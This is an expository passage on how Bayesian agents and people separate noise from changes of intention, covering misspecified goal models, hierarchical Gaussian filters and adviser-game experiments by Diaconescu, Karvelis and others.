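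Animal experiments suggest that brains consider both noise and change. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Those that then experienced a few tones without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals rewarded after only half of the cues were slower to stop responding when the rewards ended than animals rewarded after every cue. The joint model reproduces both results because it treats a sudden break in a reliable pattern as a sign of change and steady unpredictability as noise. A model that considers only volatility would wrongly predict faster learning after the half-rewarded training.

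The volatility-blind learner resembles rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about threats and rewards. Healthy rats learned faster after a change in what a signal predicted, while rats with the damage learned more slowly. Piray and Daw acknowledge that their simulations leave out many details of the experiments and that individual results may have other explanations.

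They also warn that studies using volatility-only models may have mistaken differences in how people handle noise for differences in how they handle volatility. They include a study of how people infer an adviser's intentions, which the section on advisers describes.

### A loyal adviser who slips and a fickle one who doesn't

The same confusion can arise over an adviser's intentions. Suppose one adviser always means to help but gets 20% of his tips wrong at random. A second never makes a mistake, but before each tip there is a 32% chance that he switches between helping and misleading. With either adviser, there is a 68% chance that two consecutive tips are both right or both wrong. But after a wrong tip, the next one has an 80% chance of being right if it comes from the first adviser, and a 32% chance if it comes from the second.

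A noise-blind agent learning from the loyal adviser's record sees his tips switch between accurate and inaccurate on 32% of occasions and concludes that his intention changes that often. After every inaccurate tip, it is certain that he has turned against it and gives his next tip only a 32% chance of being accurate.

A volatility-blind agent makes the opposite mistake. Half of the fickle adviser's tips are accurate in the long run, so the agent eventually decides that his tips are worthless and forecasts 50% every time. Its forecasts are calibrated, but it ignores the useful information in his last tip.

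The volatility-blind agent makes a more harmful error when an adviser changes sides once and stays there. Suppose 40 of his first 50 tips are accurate, and then he begins to mislead the agent 80% of the time. After 25 more tips, 45 of the 75 have been accurate. If the agent initially considers all noise levels below 50% equally likely, it is still about 96% sure that he means to help, and it attributes his inaccurate tips to frequent mistakes.

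#### Why yes-or-no outcomes make it harder

The agent has less information when a tip can only be right or wrong. Wrong tips don't differ in how wrong they are, and the probability p that a tip is right also determines the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p). An experimenter therefore can't add noise without changing the probability. For example, Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) made a task noisier in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* by using reward probabilities of 30% and 70% instead of 20% and 80%. The HGF's adviser model has the same limitation because it has only one number for the adviser's tendency.

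Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, use a model designed for such outcomes. It has a hidden state with two values, here an intention to help or to mislead. The state switches with probability v, and noise reverses the outcome with probability s. If r is the agent's probability that the adviser meant to help last time, then

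$$q = (1 - v)r + v(1 - r), \qquad r' = \frac{q\,\ell}{q\,\ell + (1 - q)(1 - \ell)}$$

The probability, before the agent sees the tip, that he means to help now is q. The likelihood ℓ is 1 − s for an accurate tip and s for a misleading one. To learn v and s, the filter runs these equations for each pair in a grid of possible values and gives more weight to pairs that predict the outcomes well. The grid is fixed, whereas the particle filter uses random samples. In *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes*, Fang and Piray criticise earlier models for being designed for continuous outcomes and using ad hoc approximations for binary ones.

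Even with the right model, the agent needs longer patterns than in the cup example, where the variance of the differences and the correlation between consecutive differences are enough to work out both v and s. With yes-or-no outcomes, comparing neighbouring tips gives only one number, the match rate, which was 68% for both advisers, so the agent has to compare tips that are further apart. Tips two apart still match 68% of the time for the loyal adviser, but only 56% for the fickle one.

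### Evidence that separates the two

Two observations of the same intention at the same moment give a direct measure of noise. If a person's hand and gaze both indicate where the cup will go, the assistant can subtract one reading from the other, which cancels out the intended spot. If the noise in the two readings is equal and independent, the difference has variance 2s, whatever v is. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite earlier work on animal populations in which repeated counts within a survey substantially improved the separation of noise from real change. If the errors are not independent, as when a distraction pulls both hand and gaze to the left, the shared error will look like a change of mind.

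An assistant can also measure noise beforehand by asking the person to reach for a known target several times. Because the intention stays fixed, the variation between reaches is noise. In the simulations by Auger-Méthé and colleagues, supplying the true noise level reduced the share of series with badly inflated errors from 29.6% to 5.0%. If a new user hasn't done this test, the assistant could start from the noise level of earlier users, though this would mislead it about someone with an unusually unsteady hand.

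Context helps by changing how likely each explanation is before the surprise. Suppose an agent is certain that an adviser meant to help last time. It believes that he slips on 10% of tips and changes his intention before 2% of them. After a misleading tip, it should put the probability of a change at 16%. If it knows that a rival has just offered him money, and so raises the chance of a change beforehand to 30%, the probability after the same tip should be 79%. News that he was working from an outdated price list should instead make a slip more likely.

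Asking the person whether they changed their mind can be faster than waiting for more behaviour, but the agent has to treat the answer as noisy evidence. If such answers are right 90% of the time, a yes raises the probability of change from 16% to 62%. An assistant's user normally has a reason to answer truthfully, but an adviser who has started to mislead the agent would benefit from saying that he only made a mistake.

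## What happens when the person's real goal is not in the model

In the previous section, the agent's model included two explanations for a surprise, noise and a change of intention. A person may also want something the agent has never considered. Under Bayes' rule, a goal missing from the goal set stays at zero probability whatever the person does, so the agent divides all its confidence among the goals in the set.

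### The least bad goal

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as observations accumulate, a Bayesian's belief becomes confined to a certain set of hypotheses. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several false hypotheses if the model is incorrect, as it is when it omits the person's real goal. Berk gave an example in which the belief never settles into a stable division among them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that the belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that produces the data.

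In the two-goal example from the first section, the agent considers only A and B and expects 80% of steps to fit the person's goal. Suppose the person wants a third goal, C, and 55 of their first 100 steps look like steps towards A. If a share f of steps look like A and a hypothesis predicts a share p, the divergence per step is

$$D = f \ln\frac{f}{p} + (1 - f)\ln\frac{1 - f}{1 - p}$$

With f = 0.55, this is 0.159 for goal A (p = 0.8) and 0.298 for goal B (p = 0.2). Both goals describe the person badly, but B is worse by 0.139 per step. After 100 steps the odds in favour of A are e^13.9, or 4¹⁰, about a million to one, so the agent is as sure of A as it was after ten straight steps towards it.

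The agent can become this certain even when the person's real goal favours neither A nor B. If each step is equally likely to look like A or B, there is a 37% chance that one kind will outnumber the other by ten or more after 100 steps. The agent will then give odds of at least a million to one on a goal the person doesn't have. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, suggest that a similar effect explains why biologists' reconstructions of evolutionary trees often have implausibly high probabilities.

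The convergence theorems hold only under certain conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumption is not enough. They deal mainly with independent observations, whereas the steps of a walk depend on one another. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found sufficient conditions for dependent data when every hypothesis is wrong. The belief can also take a long time to reach the least bad hypothesis, and *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that it may take longer when the model is wrong than when it is right.

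#### How small an error is enough

A small difference in behaviour can reverse the agent's final belief. The fixed-reliability agent eventually becomes certain of A if 52% of someone's steps look like A, but certain of B if only 48% do.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's preferences (a reward function) from their behaviour, and researchers have studied how sensitive this inference is to errors in the behavioural model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far behaviour can depart from the standard models, including the Boltzmann model, before the inferred preferences become wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. How often real people depart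 from the model in ways that cause such large errors is an empirical question.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) contains a theoretical example in which an agent explains outcomes by blaming either herself or her circumstances. An arbitrarily small error in her model leaves the set of best-fitting explanations unchanged, but in the long run it shifts her from blaming her circumstances to blaming herself. The error makes the model fit worse when its parameters are slightly off their best values, which matters when several explanations fit equally well. An agent with an almost correct model of a person can therefore reach a quite different conclusion from an agent whose model is correct.

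### What learned precision changes

An agent that learns the reliability of the steps does better at first. If 55 of 100 steps go towards A, the best-fitting reliability is 0.55, which in the Boltzmann model corresponds to a β about a seventh as large as for 0.8. Each surplus step towards A then multiplies the odds by about 1.22 instead of 4, so the ten surplus steps give odds of about 7 to 1 for A. If the agent averages over all reliabilities between 0.5 and 1 instead of using the best-fitting one, the odds are about 5 to 1.

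Learned precision removes most of the false confidence. An assistant that acts only when it is 95% sure would now wait, because odds of 7 to 1 correspond to 88%. But the agent still gives C a probability of zero, and the improvement may not last. If the share stays at 55% for 1,000 steps, the odds for A rise to about 500 million to one, even with the reliability fitted at 0.55. The agent then believes that the person is very erratic and almost certainly wants A.

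*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) examines the case in which the evidence favours neither hypothesis. An observer watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but believes that it is biased towards either heads or tails. If the observer rules out small biases, the probability it assigns to a heads bias ends up near 0 or near 1, each half the time. The same happens to the agent with reliability fixed at 0.8. If the observer allows any bias, however small, the final probability of a heads bias is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that learns reliability is like this second observer, so when a hidden goal gives no evidence either way, it still ends up more than 90% sure of A or of B a fifth of the time.

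Autzen regards Bayesian inference as more benign when one false model is closer to the truth, because the belief then settles on the closer one. That is reassuring when predicting the coin, but an assistant acts on the goal it infers, and settling firmly on A does not help someone who wants C.

### A hidden goal that looks like a listed one

Learned precision makes no difference if the hidden goal leads the person to behave as the agent expects someone heading for A to behave. Suppose the hidden goal, C, is a shop just beyond A on the same road, and 80 of the person's first 100 steps look like steps towards A. The learned reliability is then 0.8, the same as the fixed value, so the two versions agree.

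| Steps that look like A | Fitted reliability | Odds for A, reliability fixed at 0.8 | Odds for A, reliability fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 0.55 | 1 million to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 550 of 1,000 | 0.55 | 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 500 million to 1 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 10³⁶ to 1 | 10³⁶ to 1 |

The agent's forecasts of the next step are perfectly calibrated here, but its belief about the goal is wrong. The agent could not detect the mistake from the steps so far, because a person who wanted A would have taken the same ones.

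Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, found this problem with a real robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm along a path that kept a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot's model included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person. Some of the paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred, with a high β, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other paths went close to the laptop, and when the researchers combined all twelve, β was low again, although the laptop explanation remained slightly more probable. Observing more behaviour helps only if some of it distinguishes the person's real goal from the one in the model. *GIFT* (2026) describes the same failure for learned rewards in general. If demonstrations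 cover only some situations, a robot can learn a reward that explains every demonstration and still miss the person's goal.

### A fixed plan that looks like a change of mind

A goal that is missing from the model can look like one goal for a while and then like another. Suppose someone is carrying boxes from A to B, walking ten steps each way. Their goal is always to move all the boxes. An agent whose model contains only the goals "reach A" and "reach B", with some chance of switching between them, infers that the person changes their mind every ten steps. It learns that the person has a 10% chance of switching goals at each step and that their movements contain no noise. A hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF) would represent the same mistake as high volatility.

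At each step this agent gives a 90% probability that the person will keep going the same way, and it is right nine times out of ten, so its average calibration is perfect. But it fails to predict any of the turns, all of which someone who knew the plan could predict. If the agent loses sight of the person for ten steps, its confidence in the direction it last saw decays to 55%, although by then the person will certainly be going the other way.

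The misreading also affects later tasks. Because the agent now believes this person is fickle, it will discount evidence about their goals too quickly when they do something simple, such as walking to A and staying there.

### Building up trust before a betrayal

Someone who understands the filter can exploit it. For example, an adviser may plan to mislead the agent on one important occasion. The model leaves out this goal because it treats switching sides as a random event that is equally likely whatever is at stake. By behaving reliably for a long time, the adviser lowers the agent's estimate of how often he switches sides.

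The switching model from the previous section shows how much he gains from this. Suppose the agent knows that he slips on 10% of tips. It initially estimates a 10% chance that he changes sides before any given tip, and it gives this estimate the weight of ten earlier tips. After 90 tips without a change, the estimate falls to 1%, and after 990 it falls to 0.1%. The table shows what happens when he then changes sides, assuming that the estimate stays fixed for the next few tips.

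| Tips without a change of side | Estimated chance of a change | Belief that he has turned after 1 misleading tip | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 90 | 1% | 8% | 48% | 89% |
| 990 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 45% |

Each tenfold fall in the estimate gives him about one more misleading tip before the agent reaches the same level of suspicion. The fixed-goal agent would be far slower to react, but an adviser who needs only one misleading tip gets it in any case. Just before the betrayal, the agent with the record of 90 tips expects the next one to be accurate with 89% probability, up from 82% at the start. (A long run of accurate tips also lowers an HGF's volatility estimate.)

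If the agent also learns the noise level, occasional harmless mistakes help the adviser more than a spotless record. With an estimated 1% chance of a change and a 1% slip rate, a single misleading tip makes the agent 50% sure that the adviser has turned against it. With a 10% slip rate, the same tip makes it only 8% sure. An agent might want to be forgiving because, in simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, two partners with high concern for each other quickly returned to cooperation after an isolated defection. The same tolerance would protect a partner who defects deliberately but rarely.

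The agent's best protection is to raise its estimate of the chance of a change when the adviser would gain from one, as with the rival's offer in the previous section. If the agent puts that chance at 30%, it expects an important tip to be accurate with only 66% probability, despite the adviser's long record. It can then get a second opinion before acting on the advice.

### A "none of these" hypothesis

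An agent can reserve some probability for goals it hasn't listed. To update that probability with Bayes' rule, the agent must specify how likely each step would be if the person had an unlisted goal. One simple choice is to make every step equally likely to look like A or B. Suppose the agent gives the unlisted-goal hypothesis a 1% prior and divides the rest equally between A and B.

With reliability fixed at 0.8, 55 steps toward A out of 100 make "none of these" about 97,000 times more probable than A. If the agent learns the reliability, however, the same steps raise the probability of "none of these" only from 1% to about 5%. A very erratic person who wants A and a person who wants something else take nearly the same steps, so the steps do little to distinguish them. A designer who wants the agent to notice missing goals should therefore keep it from learning very low reliabilities, for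 example by giving little prior probability to values below 0.7. The agent will then sometimes wrongly decide that a truly erratic person wants something unlisted.

The "none of these" option fails when the person is heading for a shop beyond A. After 100 steps, 80 of which look like steps toward A, the odds against "none of these" exceed ten billion to one, because it treats the steps as coin tosses and A predicts them far better.

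An agent can allow for the possibility of "none of these" when it decides what to do, without giving it a probability. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) describes a decision maker who has a list of models but worries that none is correct. The decision maker also plans for a bad case among unlisted models, taking into account how far they are from the list. An assistant using this approach would tend to choose movements that do little harm if the person wants neither A nor B. The approach can leave some options unranked, but the assistant still has to choose, because doing nothing also has consequences.

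### Checking the fit itself

Odds compare goals with each other, so they can't show that all of them fit poorly. A check of absolute fit compares the behaviour with what the best goal predicts. With a reliability of 0.8, goal A predicts that 80 out of 100 steps will look like A, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed 55 is more than six standard deviations too low. If 55% of steps looked like A from the start, the shortfall would pass three standard deviations after about 23 steps.

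When the agent learns reliability, this check passes, because a reliability of 0.55 predicts 55 steps. The warning sign is then the reliability estimate itself. Autzen makes a similar point about the coin, where the observer's belief about the size of the bias concentrates near zero even when the choice between heads and tails looks settled. He argues that a Bayesian should be "humble", a term from earlier work on model checking, and question the models as well as compare them.

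Bobu and colleagues turn this warning into a rule. The robot keeps a joint belief about the goal θ and β, and flags a problem if

$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

In words, the most probable β is below a threshold ε whichever goal the robot assumes. The threshold makes sense only if all goals use the same scale. Doubling every value in a goal and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of each goal's weights.

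A check must also test the feature that the model gets wrong. The agent watching someone carry boxes would pass a check of how often its forecasts come true but fail a check of the time between turns. Random switching with 10% probability produces stretches that average ten steps, with a standard deviation of about nine, but this person's stretches all last exactly ten. When the real goal is the shop beyond A, the model passes every check of the steps until the person walks past A.

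### Adding goals and asking

An agent whose model fits the person's behavior poorly can add a new goal to the model. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, because the new goal had no prior probability to update. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent that interprets everything through one model until the data show that a competing model is better, and treats this switch as a step outside ordinary Bayesian updating.

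Adding C can help even when the person's behaviour can't yet distinguish it from A. If C predicts the same steps as A and the two start out equally probable, they stay equally probable, so the agent's odds for A over C are even instead of infinite. The agent is then appropriately unsure which one the person wants. But the designer has to think of C first, and Bobu and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps inventing goals to fit new data may overfit the latest observations. A longer list of goals also makes a missing goal harder to detect, because some listed goal will explain almost any single action. The agent then needs to see enough varied behaviour to find that no single listed goal explains all of it.

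Asking the person can supply information that their steps don't contain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that detects which aspects of a task a person's demonstrations have covered poorly. It explains in words what it is unsure about and requests demonstrations of those aspects. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests recovered people's preferences significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. But a robot can make such requests only about aspects it can represent. For a goal outside the model, an open question such as "What are you trying to do?" is more useful than "A or B?" The agent also needs some way to use the answer, because if its goal set contains only A and B, it can interpret "neither" only as a mistake.

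An agent that asks only when it is unsure will never ask the person walking to the shop beyond A where they are going, because it is practically certain the goal is A. It should also ask before any action that would be hard to undo, however confident it is.

### Lowered precision as an alarm

Defenders of learned precision can accept that it doesn't identify the missing goal but argue that it doesn't need to. Fisac and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a lost object or pacing while on the phone. A nearby robot can't list every such activity, but it should respond to all of them in much the same way, by predicting the person's movements less confidently and leaving more room. Fisac and colleagues also suggest re-estimating the rest of the model when β drops.

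The reply is convincing when the hidden goal makes behaviour look erratic, provided the agent acts on the precision as well as the goal probabilities. After 1,000 steps with 55% towards A, the odds for A are enormous again, but the fitted reliability is still 0.55. An assistant that uses only the odds would resume steering towards A, while one that also uses the reliability would keep holding back.

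A drop in precision can still leave the agent confident about a goal. Bobu and colleagues point out that if β falls to zero for every goal, the person's actions carry no information and the agent's belief returns to its prior. An assistant that began 90% sure of A because most users want A would go back to being 90% sure.

The alarm doesn't go off when the person is heading for the shop beyond A. Nor does it go off for the person carrying boxes, where the agent raises its estimate of volatility instead. It also gives false alarms for people who want A but have difficulty steering, the very people shared autonomy is meant to help. If the assistant responds by withdrawing, they lose its help when they need it most, whereas if it asks what they want, they only have to answer a question.

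## Experiments with an adviser whose intentions change

The earlier adviser examples follow a line of psychology experiments. Researchers put participants in the agent's position, gave them an adviser who sometimes had a reason to mislead them, and compared how well different learning models explained the participants' choices. The hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF) was usually among those models.

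Behrens, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Associative learning of social value*, studied how people combine what they learn from their own rewards with what they learn from another person's advice. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* describes a later version of the game, in which people choose between a blue and a green rectangle, using recent results to work out which colour is more likely to win, and the odds sometimes reverse. Behrens and colleagues found that people learned about the advice in much the same way as about the rewards, with activity in two neighbouring parts of the brain. However, a computer generated the advice, which participants believed came from a person, so there was no real intention to infer.

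### A game in which the adviser's interests change

Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, used real advisers. They formed 16 pairs of young men who had not met before that day, with one in each pair as the player and the other as the adviser. On each of 192 trials, the player predicted whether blue or green would win a lottery. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which favoured one colour by 75:25, 65:35 or 55:45. The adviser sat opposite him, received a hint that correctly predicted the result 80% of the time, and then held up a blue or green card. On eight further trials, the player rated the adviser as helpful, uninformative or misleading.

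Each correct prediction added a point to the player's score, and each wrong or missed one took a point away. Both men could earn a bonus in Swiss francs, but at different final scores:

| Player's final score | Player's bonus | Adviser's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 66 to 94 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 to 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Above 115 | 20 | 0 |

The adviser did best if he helped the player reach 35 points and then misled him to keep him there. If the player saw through this and climbed past 50, the adviser's next best plan was to help him reach 95 and then mislead him again. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but didn't know which scores mattered.

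### Twelve models of the player

Diaconescu and colleagues compared twelve models. Each combined one of four accounts of how the player learned and chose with one of three accounts of what he relied on (the pie chart, the advice or both). The four accounts of learning and choice were:

- a three-level HGF in which higher estimated volatility also makes choices less tied to beliefs;
- a three-level HGF with a fixed amount of randomness in choices;
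- a simpler HGF that holds volatility constant;
- the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which has a fixed learning rate.

In the models that use both sources, the player's belief b that the recommended colour will win is a weighted average, and the probability that he follows the advice depends on b:

$$b = \zeta\hat\mu_1 + (1 - \zeta)c, \qquad P(\text{follow}) = \frac{b^\beta}{b^\beta + (1 - b)^\beta}$$

Here μ̂₁ is the expected accuracy of the advice, c is the pie chart's probability for the recommended colour, and ζ is the weight on the advice. As in the Boltzmann model, β sets how closely choices follow beliefs. In the fixed-randomness version, each player has a constant β. In the volatility-driven version, β = e^(−μ̂₃), where μ̂₃ is the estimated log-volatility of the adviser's intentions, so a rise of 0.69 in that estimate halves β. For a player who is 70% sure that the recommended colour will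 win, this has a large effect:

| β | Probability of following the advice |
|---|---|
| 4 | 97% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |

Volatility therefore has two effects in this version. It speeds up learning, as in any HGF, and it makes the player's choices more random even when his belief stays the same. Diaconescu and colleagues describe the more random choices as exploratory, but exploring taught the player nothing in this game, because the result showed him whether the advice had been right whichever colour he had picked. To score as many points as possible, he should always have picked the colour he thought more likely, however changeable the adviser seemed.

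### Which model won

The volatility-driven three-level HGF that used both the pie chart and the advice explained the choices best. The estimated probability that it was the best model for a randomly chosen player was 0.78. Its exceedance probability, the probability that it is the most common of the twelve models in the population, was above 0.99.

The evidence for the winning model was strong in 14 of the 16 players. The other two had advisers who never changed strategy, one always helpful and the other always uninformative, so it makes sense that a model built around changing intentions had no clear advantage for them. The winning model's expected accuracy also predicted the players' ratings of their advisers, while the Rescorla–Wagner estimate did not.

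Players predicted the right colour 73% of the time. This doesn't by itself show that they tracked intentions well, because the advisers' recommendations were correct on 74% of trials. A player who followed every recommendation might have done as well, although his adviser would have seen his score change and might have advised him differently. A player who always chose the pie chart's larger slice would have been right about 65% of the time.

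#### The blindfolded adviser

In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his cards from six decks, so he couldn't intend to help or mislead. Each deck was right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck each card came from and knew that the decks differed in accuracy, but not by how much. They were right only 64% of the time, about as often as if they had used the pie chart alone. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.28, compared with 0.39 in the main task.

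The three-level HGF again beat the models that did not include changing volatility. But volatility-driven choice did not beat fixed randomness, and the two were nearly tied (exceedance probability 0.54). Diaconescu and colleagues suggest that people rely more on advice when someone gives it intentionally.

The two tasks differed in how much players had to learn as well as in intention. A player who learned the accuracy of each deck could have been right 80% of the time by following the good decks and contradicting the bad ones. That required six separate estimates instead of one, which none of the twelve models included. The control therefore doesn't show whether players did worse because the advice was unintentional or because six decks were harder to learn about than one person.

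### Advisers who confused their players

After the game, four advisers said they had tried to help throughout. Three said they had tried to confuse the player from the beginning, and the other nine had switched between helping and misleading as their bonuses encouraged. The three who tried to confuse the player gave correct advice 56% of the time and were the only advisers to earn their larger bonus. Lying consistently would have worked less well, because a player can learn as much from advice that is wrong 80% of the time as from advice that is right 80% of the time.

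These three advisers never changed their strategy, yet when the researchers fitted the HGF to one of their players, his estimated volatility rose over the course of the game and his beliefs about the advice changed quickly. Diaconescu and colleagues consider this fast learning appropriate for random advice, but when advice has a steady 56% chance of being right, a player should learn slowly, averaging over many tips. This player was protected mainly by giving the advice a weight of only 0.12 and relying almost entirely on the pie chart.

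The player may have mistaken noise for change, or the model may have misclassified noise as change in his case. None of the twelve models could learn noise and volatility separately, so comparing them can't distinguish these possibilities. Piray and Daw's warning about volatility-only models therefore applies to the differences between players in this study.

### A player who updated slowly

Two players had advisers who helped for roughly the first half of the game and then began to mislead, but the players responded differently to the change. According to the fitted model, one player's estimate of the advice's accuracy rose to about 0.9 over the first 80 trials, while his estimate of volatility fell. When the adviser changed, he learned faster and revised both estimates.

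The other player also recognised the change, but he revised his estimates much more slowly. His initial beliefs had been close to how the adviser behaved in the first half, so nothing had prompted him to revise them. His values of ω and ϑ in the model were also low, so he expected little drift in the adviser's tendency to help or in the volatility of that tendency. Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that he remained relatively confident in his original estimate of volatility. The fixed-goal agent has the same problem in a more severe form.

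The player never reported that confidence, which is a quantity in the fitted model. He might instead have blamed the first misleading tips on the adviser's hints, which were wrong 20% of the time.

### Why choices don't reveal calibration

Diaconescu and colleagues didn't ask players how confident they were, and their confidence can't be inferred from their choices alone. Doubling the log-odds of every belief b and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, a player follows the advice 97% of the time if they are 70% sure with β = 4, 84% sure with β = 2, or 97% sure with β = 1. Fitting an HGF can distinguish these possibilities only by assuming that people's beliefs follow its equations. If a player is more confident than the equations imply, the model can still fit their choices with a different β.

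The weighted average b isn't a calibrated belief either. Suppose the pie chart gives blue a 65% chance and an adviser known to be honest recommends blue. His hints are right 80% of the time whichever colour wins, so Bayes' rule puts the probability of blue at 88%. The weighted average gives 71% with the average player's ζ of 0.39, and it can't exceed 80% with any weight, even though two independent pieces of evidence for the same colour should make the player more confident than either does alone.

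Diaconescu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people did not become more confident in their choices as the advice became more accurate. If that holds in their game, players could follow a good adviser more often without their confidence rising to match his accuracy.

#### Wagers as a measure of confidence

Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020), in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, came closer to measuring confidence by asking people to bet on their predictions. They analysed data from 38 people who each played 160 trials in a brain scanner, watching video recordings of advisers from an earlier live game. Participants had to learn the odds of each colour from past results because there was no pie chart. The researchers independently varied whether the odds and the advice were stable or volatile. After each prediction, the participant bet between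 1 and 10 points, gaining that number if the prediction was right and losing it if the prediction was wrong.

The winning model, out of nine, had an exceedance probability of about 0.99. It weighted each source by its share of the total precision. For example, if someone's prediction from the advice is three times as precise as their prediction from past results, the advice gets a weight of 75%, before any personal bias towards one source. This addresses a weakness of the 2014 model, which kept each player's weight on the advice constant, so a player who turned to the pie chart whenever his adviser seemed changeable would have looked more random, even if each choice was deliberate. In simulations, an agent that ignored volatility earned 21.6 fewer points on average than one that tracked it.

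The advice and the card odds were about equally informative on average, but participants relied more on the advice than its estimated precision justified. However, they wagered less when the model estimated that the adviser was more volatile.

People who wagered more tended to have higher total scores, with a correlation of 0.37 in stable phases and 0.30 in volatile ones. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show that wagers became less informative in volatile phases. These correlations don't establish calibration, because the score includes the wagers. Anyone who is right more than half the time will tend to score more by betting more, even if their bets don't vary with their chance of being right.

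A wager also doesn't translate into a probability. If someone has a probability p of being right, a bet of w points earns them w(2p − 1) points on average. A person who is indifferent to risk should therefore bet all ten points whenever p is above one half. A bet of six could reflect moderate confidence or a strong dislike of losing. Researchers could test calibration by asking for a probability and paying participants according to the Brier score, which gives them a reason to answer honestly.

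### The same people two weeks later

The explanation of the slow player treats ω and ϑ as facts about how he learns. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested whether people's fitted parameters stay the same. Thirty-nine healthy people played a recorded version of the game twice, two weeks apart, with 153 trials each time. The researchers fitted an HGF to each session and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. They counted values below 0.5 as poor reliability.

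Most parameters had poor reliability. The coupling κ, which sets how strongly estimated volatility affects learning about the adviser, had a reliability of only 0.04, though this rose to 0.40 when the researchers removed four participants with an outsized effect on the result. The most reliable parameter, which measures randomness in choices, reached 0.56. Simpler behavioural measures weren't much better. The share of trials on which people chose the option more likely to win had a reliability of 0.61, and most other behavioural measures were below 0.5.

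To find the cause, Karvelis and colleagues simulated players with the fitted parameters, fitted the model to the simulated choices, and checked whether they got the same parameters back. A parameter that fails this test can't be reliable in real people. Recovery was poor for κ (0.44) and for two parameters describing people's initial beliefs, so 153 right-or-wrong results aren't enough to estimate these accurately. But ω, the baseline for how fast beliefs about the adviser change, had a recovery of 0.96 and was still unreliable across sessions. This is more likely because people played differently the second time.

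Practice explains little of this. In the second session, people followed the advice more often and started out expecting it to be more helpful, but correcting for these average shifts would raise the affected reliabilities by only 0.02 to 0.03. Karvelis and colleagues think mood, motivation or energy may account for much of the rest, but they didn't measure these. Some participants may also have suspected a trick in the first session and relaxed in the second.

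Low reliability limits what researchers can learn about individuals. The share of variation in a lasting trait that a parameter can explain by itself can't exceed the parameter's reliability, so κ could explain at most 4% at a reliability of 0.04, or 40% at 0.40. In the 2014 study, κ and ω together explained half of the variation in players' scores on an empathy questionnaire. The reliability figures may not apply to that study, because it used a live version of the game. Still, the study had only 16 players, and κ was higher in those whose advisers changed strategy, which suggests that κ partly reflected the adviser each player had.

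In their 2020 study, Diaconescu and colleagues reported that they could recover all parameters well, but their standard was lenient. They required a Cohen's f of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the true and recovered values.

Conclusions about groups are better supported. In both sessions that Karvelis and colleagues ran, people rated the adviser as more helpful when he actually was, and the model's estimates of his helpfulness agreed with their ratings.

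### Do brain responses follow the filter's order?

The HGF must first compute the prediction errors about the result and the advice, and the precision of its belief about the adviser. It then computes the volatility prediction error and, last, the precision of its belief about volatility. Researchers have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, to look for the same order in people.

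Diaconescu, Litvak and colleagues (2017), in *A computational hierarchy in human cortex*, measured EEG in 48 men over 210 trials with prerecorded advisers. Signals related to the three early prediction errors peaked between 134 and 258 milliseconds after the result appeared. The signal for advice precision followed at 352 milliseconds, the volatility prediction error at 398 and volatility precision at 534. Six quantities can come in 720 orders, of which 24 fit the HGF, so a match would have a 1 in 30 chance if all orders were equally likely. Another 47 men played the game in a brain scanner, and model comparisons in both groups again favoured the three-level HGF.

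Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, reproduced only part of this order with 43 people and 170 trials. The signal for the advice prediction error peaked at 445 milliseconds, and the signal for the volatility prediction error followed at 535. But the signal for volatility precision, which should have come last, appeared at about 320, and they found no significant signal for advice precision. They suggest that the brain may compute precisions and prediction errors in parallel, or use a different algorithm. The order of the steps is weak evidence about calibration, because a badly overconfident HGF runs the same steps in the same order as a well-calibrated one.

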